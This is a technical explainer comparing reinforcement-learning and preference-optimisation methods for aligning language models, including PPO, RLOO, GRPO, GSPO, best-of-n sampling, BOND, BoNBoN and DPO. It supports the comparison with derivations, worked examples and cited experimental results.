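Although GRPO became popular for reasoning tasks with verifiable rewards, DeepSeek also used it with reward models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits it with bringing the model closer to human preferences and raising its benchmark scores, especially where there was little data for supervised fine-tuning.

### The experiments against PPO

By 2024 PPO had become the standard algorithm for RLHF, but Ahmadian and colleagues argued that it was a poor fit. PPO was designed for policies that often start from random weights, where one bad update can ruin training. A fine-tuned language model is already competent when RLHF begins, and it puts most of its probability on a few tokens at a time. In a Llama model with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the most likely token had about 60% of the probability after the first step of generation, and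 the top 16 had more than 90%. Ahmadian and colleagues therefore expected gradients to be fairly stable, so that PPO's methods for reducing noise would add bias for little benefit.

"Back to Basics" (Ahmadian et al., 2024) tested which parts of PPO are needed for RLHF by removing them. Reward was highest with λ at 1, where bias from the value model is lowest, and fell steadily as λ was reduced. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and turning it off slightly improved performance. The paper also questioned estimating a value for each token, since the reward model scores only complete responses. REINFORCE and RLOO instead treat the whole response as one action.

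They then compared the algorithms on summaries of Reddit posts and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. GPT-4 compared each model's response with the original one in the dataset. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which it preferred the model's response. "Simplified PPO" keeps the value model but drops the clip and the ratio and sets λ to 1.

| Algorithm | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
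|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Simplified PPO | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, two samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

RLOO, which uses no value model, did best in every column. The size of its lead over PPO is less certain. GPT-4 chose the more helpful answer, and on the Llama dialogues PPO's responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO with four samples, so the difference in length may have affected the comparison. The researchers tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. They did not check GPT-4's judgements against people's or study overoptimisation. The finding about clipping comes from runs with two updates per batch, where the policy was unlikely to move far from the one that wrote the responses.

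The results are still good evidence that RLHF can work well without a value model, and many developers have since stopped using one. The clipped ratio has stayed in use longer, partly because later systems train on responses from older policies.

### Ratios for whole responses

Training on long chains of reasoning exposed a weakness in clipping each token separately. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio passes the upper limit. Rare tokens are especially likely to pass this limit, and some may begin an important step in the reasoning. Ratios are also unstable in *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their weights for each token. A tiny numerical difference can send a token through different weights and sharply change its probability.

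*Group sequence policy optimisation* (GSPO), a 2025 successor to GRPO, uses one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios. If four tokens have ratios of 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.9, their product is 1.35, and its fourth root is 1.08. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, GRPO would clip the first token if the advantage were positive, while GSPO would keep all four and weight them by 1.08. *Clipped importance sampling policy optimisation* (CISPO) keeps a separate ratio for each token, clips it, and uses the result to weight that token's gradient. The first token would therefore still contribute to the gradient, with a weight of 1.2.

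Using a single ratio also has drawbacks. *HISPO* (2026) objects that GSPO treats all parts of a long chain of reasoning alike. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that when the ratio goes out of range, GSPO discards every token, including those whose probabilities have barely changed. Large changes in the middle of a response can also average out, so they are not clipped.

It's not clear that GSPO works because of its more suitable weights. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested a version without the weights that kept the clipping for whole responses, using a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and maths problems. Its learning curves mostly overlapped with those of the full method. This suggests that the benefit comes from leaving out responses whose probabilities have changed too much, but the evidence is preliminary and comes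 from one model and dataset.

The table compares the algorithms when they use a learned reward and a KL penalty.

| Algorithm | Baseline | Use of the ratio | Models in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Often a running average | None | Policy, reference, reward |
| PPO | Value model's prediction for each token | Clipped objective for each token | Policy, reference, reward, value |
| RLOO | Average of the other responses | None | Policy, reference, reward |
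| GRPO | Group average | Clipped objective for each token | Policy, reference, reward |
| GSPO | Group average | Clipped objective for each response | Policy, reference, reward |
| CISPO | Group average | Clipped weight for each token | Policy, reference, reward |

Training needs no reward model if the reward is verifiable, and no reference model if β is zero. When both conditions hold, GRPO needs only the policy, while PPO also needs a value model.

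### Training on responses from an older policy

Responses from reasoning models can range from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens, so if each update waits for every response, a single slow one can leave most of the processors idle. Many developers therefore use *asynchronous* training, in which some processors generate responses continuously while others update the weights. The run in *Training Large Language Models for Small-Molecule Design with Synthetic Task Scaling* (2026) let the policy generating responses fall at most two updates behind the one being trained. New weights could arrive partway through a response, so different parts of it could come from different versions of the policy.

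*COPC* (2026) measured training steps 1.7 times as fast as those of synchronous PPO, and its performance gains persisted when the sampling policy was 64 steps behind the policy being trained. Its method corrects the advantages as well as the token ratios, because an advantage calculated from an old policy's response reflects how that policy would have continued the response.

The sampler and trainer can assign slightly different probabilities to each token even when they have the same weights. Developers generate text with software built for speed and compute gradients with different software, and the two may round numbers differently or add them in a different order. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example from a four-bit format, in which (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2.

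A common correction is *truncated importance sampling*, which multiplies each token's contribution by the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's, up to a cap that is often 2. If the trainer gives a token a probability of 4% and the sampler gave it 1%, the ratio is 4, but a cap of 2 reduces the weight to 2. The cap stops rare tokens from dominating the update but leaves the correction incomplete when it applies.

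Marek and Ryabinin trace the resulting instability to the identity that makes baselines harmless. The average of ∇ln policy is zero only if the tokens are sampled from the same distribution that appears in the logarithm. Suppose the trainer gives each of two tokens 50%, but the sampler gives them 60% and 40%, and every response earns a reward of 1. Neither token is better, yet the average update raises the first token's adjustable number by 0.1 times the learning rate. The trainer moves towards the sampler, which then receives the trainer's new weights and distorts them again, so the error can grow with every round. They call this *drift*. GRPO's group average reduces drift but doesn't remove it, because the expected advantage can be positive or negative partway through a response even when the average advantage across the whole group is zero.

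Their remedy, *score centering*, calculates the average of ∇ln policy under the sampler's probabilities and subtracts it from each token's gradient. In the two-token example, this cancels the update exactly. Storing every probability for a batch of 1,024 long responses could take 20 terabytes, so they recorded the probabilities of only the 128 most likely tokens at each position and approximated the rest. This added less than 1% to the training time.

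Marek and Ryabinin tested score centering on maths problems with a 30-billion-parameter model, reducing the sampler's precision to increase the mismatch. With mild reductions, training was stable without any correction. With the most severe reduction, score centering reached 30% accuracy on the training problems, truncated importance sampling reached 12%, and every other method ended below 5%. They made the mismatch unusually severe so that failures would appear in short runs. They expect milder errors to cause similar failures over longer training, but these experiments do not show how often that happens.

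The best correction also depends on the source of the mismatch. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) found in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that rounding errors stay roughly constant during training, while the gap from an outdated sampler grows with each update. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 40 steps on an arithmetic puzzle. With an up-to-date, precise sampler, its accuracy rose from 8.2% to 46.5%. With a low-precision sampler, score centering also reached 46.5%. With a sampler that never updated its initial weights, score centering reached 12.2%, truncated importance sampling 20.9%, and the two together 32.0%. Their own method, which also updates the sampler when the gap becomes too large, reached 31.7%.

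PPO's clip can fail in this setting if it uses the wrong old policy. In Marek and Ryabinin's experiments, PPO still worked with an outdated sampler, but in those of Li and colleagues its accuracy fell to zero. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the policy in the ratio's denominator. They had used the trainer's weights from just before each batch, so the clip did not account for how far the trainer had already moved from the sampler. Using the sampler's weights avoids this, but *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) notes that an asynchronous system may no longer have the trainer's probabilities for those weights. Developers then have to approximate the probabilities.

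More recent work combines or refines these corrections. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the fixed cap on importance weights with one that tightens as the model becomes more confident in a token. On three mixture-of-experts models, this method had the highest average score across five benchmarks among those tested. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) combines score centering with a KL penalty measured from the sampling policy rather than the original reference model. Most of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers. The same update applies to a learned reward, but a noisier reward could change how much each correction helps.

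## The case for generating several answers and keeping the best

One argument for best-of-n sampling is that it saves the work of training the policy. There are no gradients to estimate, no learning rate to tune and no risk that an unstable update ruins the policy. It also does not need access to the weights, so it works on a model that another company serves through an API.

A developer who finds a flaw in the reward model can replace that model without retraining the language model. Setting n, the number of answers generated, to 1 restores the original model's behaviour exactly. The developer can also choose n separately for each request, perhaps 1 for a simple lookup and 64 for a hard question.

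*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes best-of-n sampling as a simple alternative to expensive fine-tuning. Developers of reasoning models have tried similar selection. According to Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling*, Anthropic's researchers sampled several independent thought processes and picked one. They could choose by majority vote, by asking another model to check the work, or by using a learned scoring function. The last option amounts to best-of-n.

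### The probability of each response

To return a response y, best-of-n must draw it at least once and draw nothing that scores higher. Let F(y) be the probability that one sample from the reference model scores no higher than y, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. All n samples score no higher than y with probability F(y)^n. In some of those cases every sample scores below y, so y never came up. Subtracting them gives

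best-of-n(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove this for any finite set of responses with no tied scores.

In the earlier example, the reference model gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Best-of-4 returns A only if all four samples are A, which happens with probability 0.6^4, or 0.13. It returns B with probability 0.9^4 − 0.6^4, or 0.53, and C with probability 1 − 0.9^4, or 0.34. The table compares best-of-4 with the optimum that training aims for. The *win rate* is the chance that a response scores higher than a single response from the reference model, counting a tie as half a win.

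| | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference, in nats | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 50.0% |
| Best-of-4 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.21 | 0.52 | 76.0% |
| Trained optimum, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 69.3% |
| Trained optimum, β = 0.755 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 1.26 | 0.52 | 75.4% |

Best-of-4 and the optimum at β = 1 return C equally often, but best-of-4 returns A less than half as often. Best-of-4 is also further from the reference model, so the optimum at β = 0.755, which has the same KL divergence as best-of-4, is a fairer comparison. That optimum has the higher average reward, because no policy can have a higher one at that divergence, but best-of-4 has a slightly higher win rate.

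The two measures disagree because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. If C's reward were 20 instead of 2, best-of-4 would return each response as often as before, but the optimum at β = 1 would return C almost every time.

### How far best-of-n moves from the reference model

When a model can write a huge number of responses, each with a tiny probability, one formula gives the KL divergence for any reward model. Let u be the fraction of the reference model's responses that score below y. For a random response from the reference model, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of n such values is below u with probability u^n, and differentiating this gives a density of n × u^(n−1). The reference density is 1, so

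best-of-n(y) / reference(y) = n × u^(n−1)

With n = 4, a response at the very top becomes four times as likely as before, and one in the middle becomes half as likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the responses that best-of-n returns:

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u)

The average of ln u is the integral of n × u^(n−1) × ln u from 0 to 1, which equals −1/n. Therefore

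KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Researchers had used this formula since at least 2020, often as if it were exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound. In the three-response example, it gives 0.64 nats for best-of-4, but the true value is 0.52. The formula overestimates because it counts choosing one sample over another as a change even when both are the same response, and four samples from three possible responses must include a repeat.

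The formula's error can grow without limit. For a model with two equally likely responses, the true divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 3.17 at n = 64.

For long, open-ended answers, the formula is usually accurate. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely response. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 64 is below 0.01 nats. They found larger errors when they tested a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma on prompts with predictable answers, such as a question about the capital of France. They also propose an estimator that uses the returned response's probability under the reference model, and it closely followed the true divergence in their examples.

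The correction favours best-of-n, because studies that plotted its reward against the formula overstated how far it moved from the reference model. Its true trade-off between reward and distance from that model is at least as good as they reported. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) therefore treats the formula as a bound when comparing the best-of-n distribution with the trained optimum.

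### Logarithmic growth

The divergence grows slowly with n, and once n is large, each doubling adds about 0.7 nats. The values in the table rest on the assumption that repeated responses are rare.

| n | KL, in nats | Win rate according to the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

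Hilton and Gao of OpenAI conclude in *Measuring Goodhart's Law* (2022) that best-of-n suits only a small amount of optimisation. In tasks such as summarisation, they could typically train a policy to about 10 nats from its starting point before the true reward began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 responses to each question to move that far.

Best-of-n also has a fixed limit that training does not. It can make a response at most n times as likely, because the chance of drawing that response at least once in n attempts is at most n times the chance of drawing it in one. If the ideal answer has a probability of one in a billion, best-of-64 will return it with a probability of at most 64 in a billion.

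Hilton and Gao report that best-of-n achieves more improvement than reinforcement learning at the same small KL divergence. A trained policy can diverge in ways that do nothing for the reward, such as preferring certain phrases, while best-of-n changes probabilities only according to the score. Beirami and colleagues cite several experiments in which best-of-n achieved better win rates than reinforcement learning at the same divergence. They consider values of n below 1,000 enough for very good trade-offs between win rate and divergence.

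### Choosing n for each request

Because the gains shrink as n grows, a developer can save computation by stopping early when a good response has already appeared. Suppose the best response so far scores higher than a fraction u of what the model would write for that prompt. Drawing m more responses raises this fraction, on average, by

(1 − u) − (1 − u^(m+1))/(m + 1)

If the best response so far is at the 80th percentile, four more samples will improve on it by about 6.6 percentile points on average, compared with only 0.5 if it is at the 95th.

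Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, build a rule on this calculation. Their program generates a first batch of responses, then compares the expected gain from a second batch with the computation and waiting time it would take. A slow first batch suggests that the server is busy, so the program continues only if the expected gain is larger. It estimates the true percentile from the first batch's scores, using a regression fitted to other prompts. In simulations, the rule matched the reward of a fixed n with a lower combined total of computation and waiting time.

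Other rules draw responses one at a time until a score passes a threshold. In experiments from *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025), adaptive stopping matched the reward of a fixed n with 15–35% fewer responses on average. But a sequential rule makes the user wait for each decision, whereas a program can generate a fixed set of responses in parallel. Jacobson and colleagues think halving the computation is rarely worth doubling the wait, so their own method stops after two batches.

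Compared with a fixed n, stopping at a threshold gives a higher win rate for the same average number of draws, but a lower one for the same KL divergence. If one response in four passes, the program needs four draws on average, and the result has a win rate of 87.5%, compared with 80% for best-of-4. Its divergence is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, more than twice that of best-of-4. Best-of-10 has almost the same divergence and a win rate of 90.9%.

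A developer can estimate the effect of many values of n from a single set of samples. Four scored responses form six possible pairs. Ranked from highest score to lowest, the responses win three, two, one and none of these pairs, so weighting their true rewards by 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0 gives an estimate of the true reward for best-of-2. Hilton and Gao describe the general version, which uses every subset of size n, so studying how the true reward changes as n rises takes little compute.

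### The WebGPT experiment

At OpenAI, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) compared best-of-n directly with reinforcement learning in *WebGPT*. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser. The model received web pages as text and issued commands to search Bing, follow a link or save a quotation. After browsing, it wrote an answer of about a paragraph that cited its quotations. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

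The researchers collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. They trained the final reward models on about 16,000 of the comparisons and used the rest for evaluation. Starting from the same supervised model with 175 billion parameters, they then optimised against a learned reward using either PPO with a KL penalty or best-of-64.

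Labellers preferred the best-of-64 answers to the starting model's answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning. If the Bradley–Terry model held exactly, these rates would imply that labellers would prefer best-of-64 to the trained model in about 61% of direct comparisons.

Nakano and colleagues suggested several possible reasons why best-of-64 did better than reinforcement learning. It used far more computation for each answer. Its 64 attempts could also cover many more websites, and the reward model scored them only after the browsing was done, which helps when a search may find nothing useful. The reward model had been trained mostly on answers from the supervised model or best-of-n, which may have made its scores more reliable for best-of-n than for the trained policy. Finally, reinforcement learning had settings that needed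 tuning, unlike best-of-n.

The experiment didn't separate these causes, which have different implications. Extra attempts should help on many tasks, but visiting more websites helps only with browsing. Collecting comparisons of the trained policy's own answers might have reduced the problem with the reward model. The trained policy also wrote one answer for every 64 that best-of-n produced, so the result doesn't show which method works better with equal computation.

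Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n brought little benefit. The researchers thought this might be because both optimised the same reward model, which reinforcement learning could easily over-optimise. Training also made the policy's answers less varied, so best-of-n had fewer distinct answers to choose from. Reinforcement learning did help when the model had to give its first answer, and the researchers concluded that it was useful when computation at inference time was limited.

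"WebGPT: Browser-assisted question-answering with human feedback" examined how to divide a fixed amount of inference compute between a larger model and more samples. The efficient choices included best-of-4 with 760 million parameters, best-of-16 with 13 billion and best-of-64 with 175 billion. Generating several samples was usually worthwhile, but beyond a certain number it was better to use the compute for a larger model. Labellers preferred the answers of the largest of these systems to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

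The measured improvement from reinforcement learning also depended on the baseline, and looked much larger before the researchers tuned the supervised model's training length and sampling temperature. WebGPT is good evidence that best-of-n competed seriously with the PPO of 2021, but it doesn't establish how best-of-n compares with today's training methods.

### Why best-of-n is close to optimal in win rate

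Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) offer a theoretical reason for this success in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. They asked which policy has the highest win rate against the reference model at a given KL divergence.

A response that scores above a fraction u of the reference model's responses beats a random one of them with probability u, so a policy's win rate is its average value of u. Maximising the win rate while limiting divergence from the reference model is the same problem as training with a KL penalty, with u in place of the reward. By the earlier formula for the optimum, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(c × u) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1, where a larger c allows more divergence. Best-of-n multiplies the reference probability by n × u^(n−1) instead.

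These two multipliers have similar shapes. At the same divergence as best-of-4, the best policy makes a top-scoring response about 4.95 times as likely and a middling one 0.42 times as likely, while best-of-4 makes them 4 and 0.5 times as likely.

If best-of-n draws n samples and the reference model draws one more, each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1). For best-of-2 this is 66.7%, while the best policy at the same divergence reaches 67.6%. For best-of-4 the figures are 80.0% and 80.4%. Gui and colleagues show that the gap is largest at n = 2, where it is less than one percentage point.

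The theorem assumes that scores vary continuously, so ties never occur. Beirami and colleagues prove that n/(n + 1) is only an upper bound when responses repeat. In the three-response example, best-of-4 still wins 76.0% of the time, close to the best possible policy's 76.1%.

Gui and colleagues argue that best-of-n has another advantage because it never has to estimate KL divergence. Training algorithms estimate it from samples, and a policy can exploit errors in the estimate. In their experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, best-of-n achieved a high win rate with little change in the length of its answers. Models trained by DPO and a related method reached comparable win rates only when their answers were almost twice the original length, and their estimated divergence did not reflect the added length. The comparison did not include PPO.

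### What win rate leaves out

Win rate counts a response that is slightly better than its rival as much as one that is far better. Gui and colleagues defend this for rewards learned from pairwise choices, which they argue reveal only the order of responses. They accept that win rate is unsuitable when rewards have a meaningful scale.

Best-of-n can earn a much lower average reward than the best policy with the same divergence from the original model. An example in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* has three responses with probabilities of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.82. Best-of-4 earns an average of 0.24, while the best policy with the same divergence would earn 0.32. Best-of-4 mostly replaces the worst response with the middle one, which ranks higher but adds little reward.

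The proposed remedy, *soft best-of-n*, chooses among the n samples at random, giving each a weight of exp(r/λ). As n grows, the result approaches the trained optimum with β equal to λ, and the divergence between them shrinks in proportion to 1/n. When λ is very small, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. The developer can control the trade-off by adjusting λ, without any training, but strongly favouring high rewards requires many samples.

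The theorem also uses the same reward model to pick the answer and to score the comparison. By that standard, best-of-64 should beat a single sample about 98.5% of the time. In WebGPT, people preferred it 68% of the time. Some of the difference arises because people don't always choose even a clearly better answer, but some may come from errors in the reward model.

Theorists disagree about how well best-of-n copes with such errors. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) studied the average true reward when a reward model has a typical error of ε on the reference model's responses. Under favourable conditions, the best methods fall short of a good comparison policy by an amount proportional to ε. Best-of-n can fall short in proportion to ε^(2/3), even with the ideal n. Ignoring constants, these shortfalls are 0.001 and 0.01 when ε is 0.001. Best-of-n matches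 the best rate if no response is many times more likely under the comparison policy than under the reference model, but Huang and colleagues expect that condition to fail often.

Sriraman and Block (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion a year later in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They measured performance by the true win rate instead of the average true reward, and the reward model's error by how often it misranks a pair of responses. They proved that, under these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The earlier proof had relied on rare responses with very high true rewards, which can greatly change an average but hardly affect how often one policy beats another.

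Which result matters more depends on the application. Win rate suits a chatbot whose developer learns only which of two replies people prefer, while average reward is more relevant if a few answers are worth far more than the rest. Under both analyses the developer has to choose n well, because when n is large enough, picking the highest-scoring response tends to favour those that the reward model overrates.

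## Methods that train on selected answers or directly on preferences

Rejection sampling and direct preference optimisation (DPO) both avoid policy gradients and aim to produce a model that needs only one sample per question. Later methods either imitate best-of-n more closely or train a model to be sampled many times.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Rejection sampling generates n responses to each training prompt and fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring one. In the earlier three-response example, a model that learned to imitate best-of-4 perfectly would return A, B and C with the same probabilities as best-of-4 (0.13, 0.53 and 0.34), but would generate only one response per prompt instead of four.

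*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta used this method for its Llama 2 chat models. Until the fourth version of its RLHF training, Meta used rejection sampling alone. After that, it applied PPO to the model that rejection sampling had produced, then sampled again. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated the answers to select from. The smaller models trained on the selected answers and so gained some of the largest model's abilities.

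The gap between the best and median scores among the samples shows roughly how much the model could gain. This gap depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are. For the Llama 2 model already trained with RLHF, the best temperature for 10 to 100 samples was between 1.2 and 1.3. Meta continued the practice a year later, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta typically drew 10 to 30 responses per prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round, and added the highest-scoring ones to its fine-tuning data.

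Repeating the process multiplies the effective number of samples. Taking the best of four samples from a model that already matches best-of-4 is the same as taking the best of 16 from the original model, so ten perfect rounds of best-of-2 would equal best-of-1,024. Real rounds fall short because the model does not learn the distribution of selected answers exactly.

The method is also wasteful, since it discards every response except the best one. Gui and colleagues fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the best of eight samples, and it improved only marginally.

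### Matching the best-of-n distribution

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) trains a model to match the best-of-n distribution. If repeated responses are rare, best-of-n multiplies a response's reference probability by a number proportional to F^(n−1), where F is the fraction of the reference model's responses that score no higher. The optimum under a KL penalty multiplies it by one proportional to exp(r/β). The two distributions are identical if r = ln F and β = 1/(n − 1). Best-of-n is therefore the solution to an ordinary RLHF problem with ln F as the reward, and choosing n sets β.

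The logarithm makes avoiding bad responses more valuable than finding excellent ones. Moving from the 10th percentile to the 20th raises this reward by 0.69, while moving from the 80th to the 90th raises it by only 0.12. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes best-of-n harder to exploit than a raw reward score.

A policy can approach the target in two ways, because KL divergence gives different results depending on which distribution comes first:

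- Minimising KL(best-of-n, policy) penalises the policy for neglecting responses that best-of-n would return. In practice this is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and it can leave the policy spread too widely.
- Minimising KL(policy, best-of-n) penalises the policy for writing responses that best-of-n would rarely return. It can make the policy's responses too uniform.

BOND minimises a weighted sum of the two divergences, known as the Jeffreys divergence. On a summarisation task with n = 8, equal weights brought the policy close to best-of-n by both measures. But the gradient of the second divergence is a policy gradient, as in REINFORCE, so BOND only partly avoids reinforcement learning.

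Large values of n make training difficult because they require many samples, and because raising F to the power n − 1 magnifies any error in estimating F. BOND therefore repeatedly trains the policy towards best-of-2, using a *moving anchor* in place of a fixed reference model. The anchor starts as a copy of the reference model, and after every step its weights move a small part of the way, for example 2%, towards the policy's weights. As the policy improves, so does the anchor, which raises the best-of-2 target.

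The practical version, J-BOND, needs three responses per prompt: two from the anchor and one from the policy. The policy trains on the better of the anchor's two responses. The policy's own response earns a reward of −ln 16 if it scores below both of them, and 0 otherwise. A median response scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −0.69, which equals its ln F value of ln 0.5.

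Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with REINFORCE on Google's Gemma 7B. They ran REINFORCE with two samples per prompt, a leave-one-out baseline and four values of β between 0.001 and 1. At the same divergence from the reference model, J-BOND reached a higher reward than REINFORCE did with any of the four values, and it did not require choosing β in advance. Google used J-BOND to train its Gemma 1.1 models. The researchers did not include PPO in the comparison, and they measured success by the reward used in training, so the results show efficient optimisation but not necessarily better answers.

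### Learning from the worst answer as well as the best

Gui and colleagues' method, BoNBoN, also uses one of the responses that rejection sampling throws away. For each prompt, the reference model writes n responses, and the training pair consists of the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring. Under best-of-n, the best response becomes more likely relative to the worst. They proved that the logarithm of this ratio rises by an average of

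(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

This increase is 1 nat for n = 2 and about 18 nats for n = 8. BoNBoN trains the policy to produce it by minimising the squared error. Because n fixes the target, the developer has no β to tune.

A loss that depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the best and worst responses can fall even when both responses become less likely. Suppose each starts with a probability of 10%. Cutting the best to 5% and the worst to 0.1% multiplies their ratio by 50, and the 14.9 percentage points they lose go to other responses. Gui and colleagues found that this probability tended to go to very long responses. They fixed this problem by adding the rejection-sampling loss, which keeps the best response likely.

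On dialogues and Reddit summaries, BoNBoN had much higher win rates than DPO and a related method, IPO, for a given change in length or KL divergence. The same reward model ranked the training samples and judged the results, so the experiment tested how well BoNBoN imitates best-of-n but did not measure the effect of errors in the reward.

### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, rearranged to give the reward:

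r(y) = β × ln[optimum(y) / reference(y)] + β × ln Z

Developers can't calculate Z, but the Bradley–Terry model doesn't need it. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β × ln Z cancels from the difference between their rewards:

r(A) − r(B) = β × ln[optimum(A) / reference(A)] − β × ln[optimum(B) / reference(B)]

The three-response example confirms this at β = 1, where the optimum multiplies C's reference probability by 3.43 and A's by 0.464. The logarithm of 3.43/0.464 is 2, which is the difference between the rewards of C and A.

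The last step is to put the policy being trained in place of the unknown optimum. The predicted probability that a labeller prefers A becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−m)]

where m = β × ln[policy(A) / reference(A)] − β × ln[policy(B) / reference(B)]

The loss for each comparison is −ln P(chosen response), the same as for a reward model. It depends only on the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to two responses already in the dataset. Training therefore needs no reward model and no new responses from the policy, and it requires two models in memory where PPO requires four.

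At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so m is 0 and every prediction is 50%. Suppose training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one. With β = 1, the prediction rises to 80%. With β = 0.1, it rises to 53%, and reaching 80% would require the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's to grow by a factor of about a million. A small β therefore lets the policy move much further from the reference model to fit the same preferences, as it does in RLHF.

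Each update makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the most weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

### The evidence for DPO

DPO is attractive because it pursues the same objective as RLHF with a procedure hardly more complicated than supervised fine-tuning. Rafailov and colleagues first tested it on a task where they could measure the true reward. A version of GPT-2 continued film reviews, and a classifier scored how positive the results were. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. Since both methods have the same objective, DPO optimised it better.

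The next experiment compared DPO with PPO by training a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature. In direct comparisons, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than the human-written ones 36% of the time, against 26% for PPO.

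The test on dialogue was weaker because the publicly available PPO model they tried did no better than its base model, so they used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO. DPO matched or beat it with one sample per question. These results showed that small models could learn from preferences without reinforcement learning, but not that DPO beats reinforcement learning in general. PPO was a modest standard, and Ahmadian and colleagues later got much better results than PPO on Reddit summaries with the simpler RLOO, which is also a reinforcement learning method.

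### Learning from a fixed dataset

The main objection to DPO is that it trains *offline*, on a fixed set of responses that often come from other models. In *online* training, the policy generates new responses as it changes, and the reward model scores them.

DPO's loss contains no term for responses outside the dataset. As with BoNBoN's ratio loss, the policy can therefore make both responses in a pair less likely and move the probability to a response that no labeller has seen. In online training, the policy would begin to generate that response, the reward model would score it, and the next update could correct the problem. This correction depends on the reward model, which may also be wrong about unfamiliar text.

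Several groups compared online and offline methods in 2024, and Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) report in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that online methods consistently performed better. The groups offered different explanations. Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs preference data covering a wider range of responses than online methods do, because otherwise it can't keep the policy close to the reference model. Xu and colleagues, who compared DPO with PPO, argued that DPO also faces a harder optimisation problem. Tang and colleagues concluded that a policy's own samples are valuable in themselves.

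These comparisons of DPO with PPO are now mainly of historical interest as a contest between two algorithms. They change the training data and the optimiser at the same time, so it is hard to tell why one method performs better.

### Why a reward model can still help

Swamy and colleagues began by noting that a reward model trained on a set of comparisons can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do, and that sampling from the policy produces no new human judgements. They proved that, under idealised conditions, RLHF and DPO end at the same policy. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions, which is plausible because developers usually build both from the same network.

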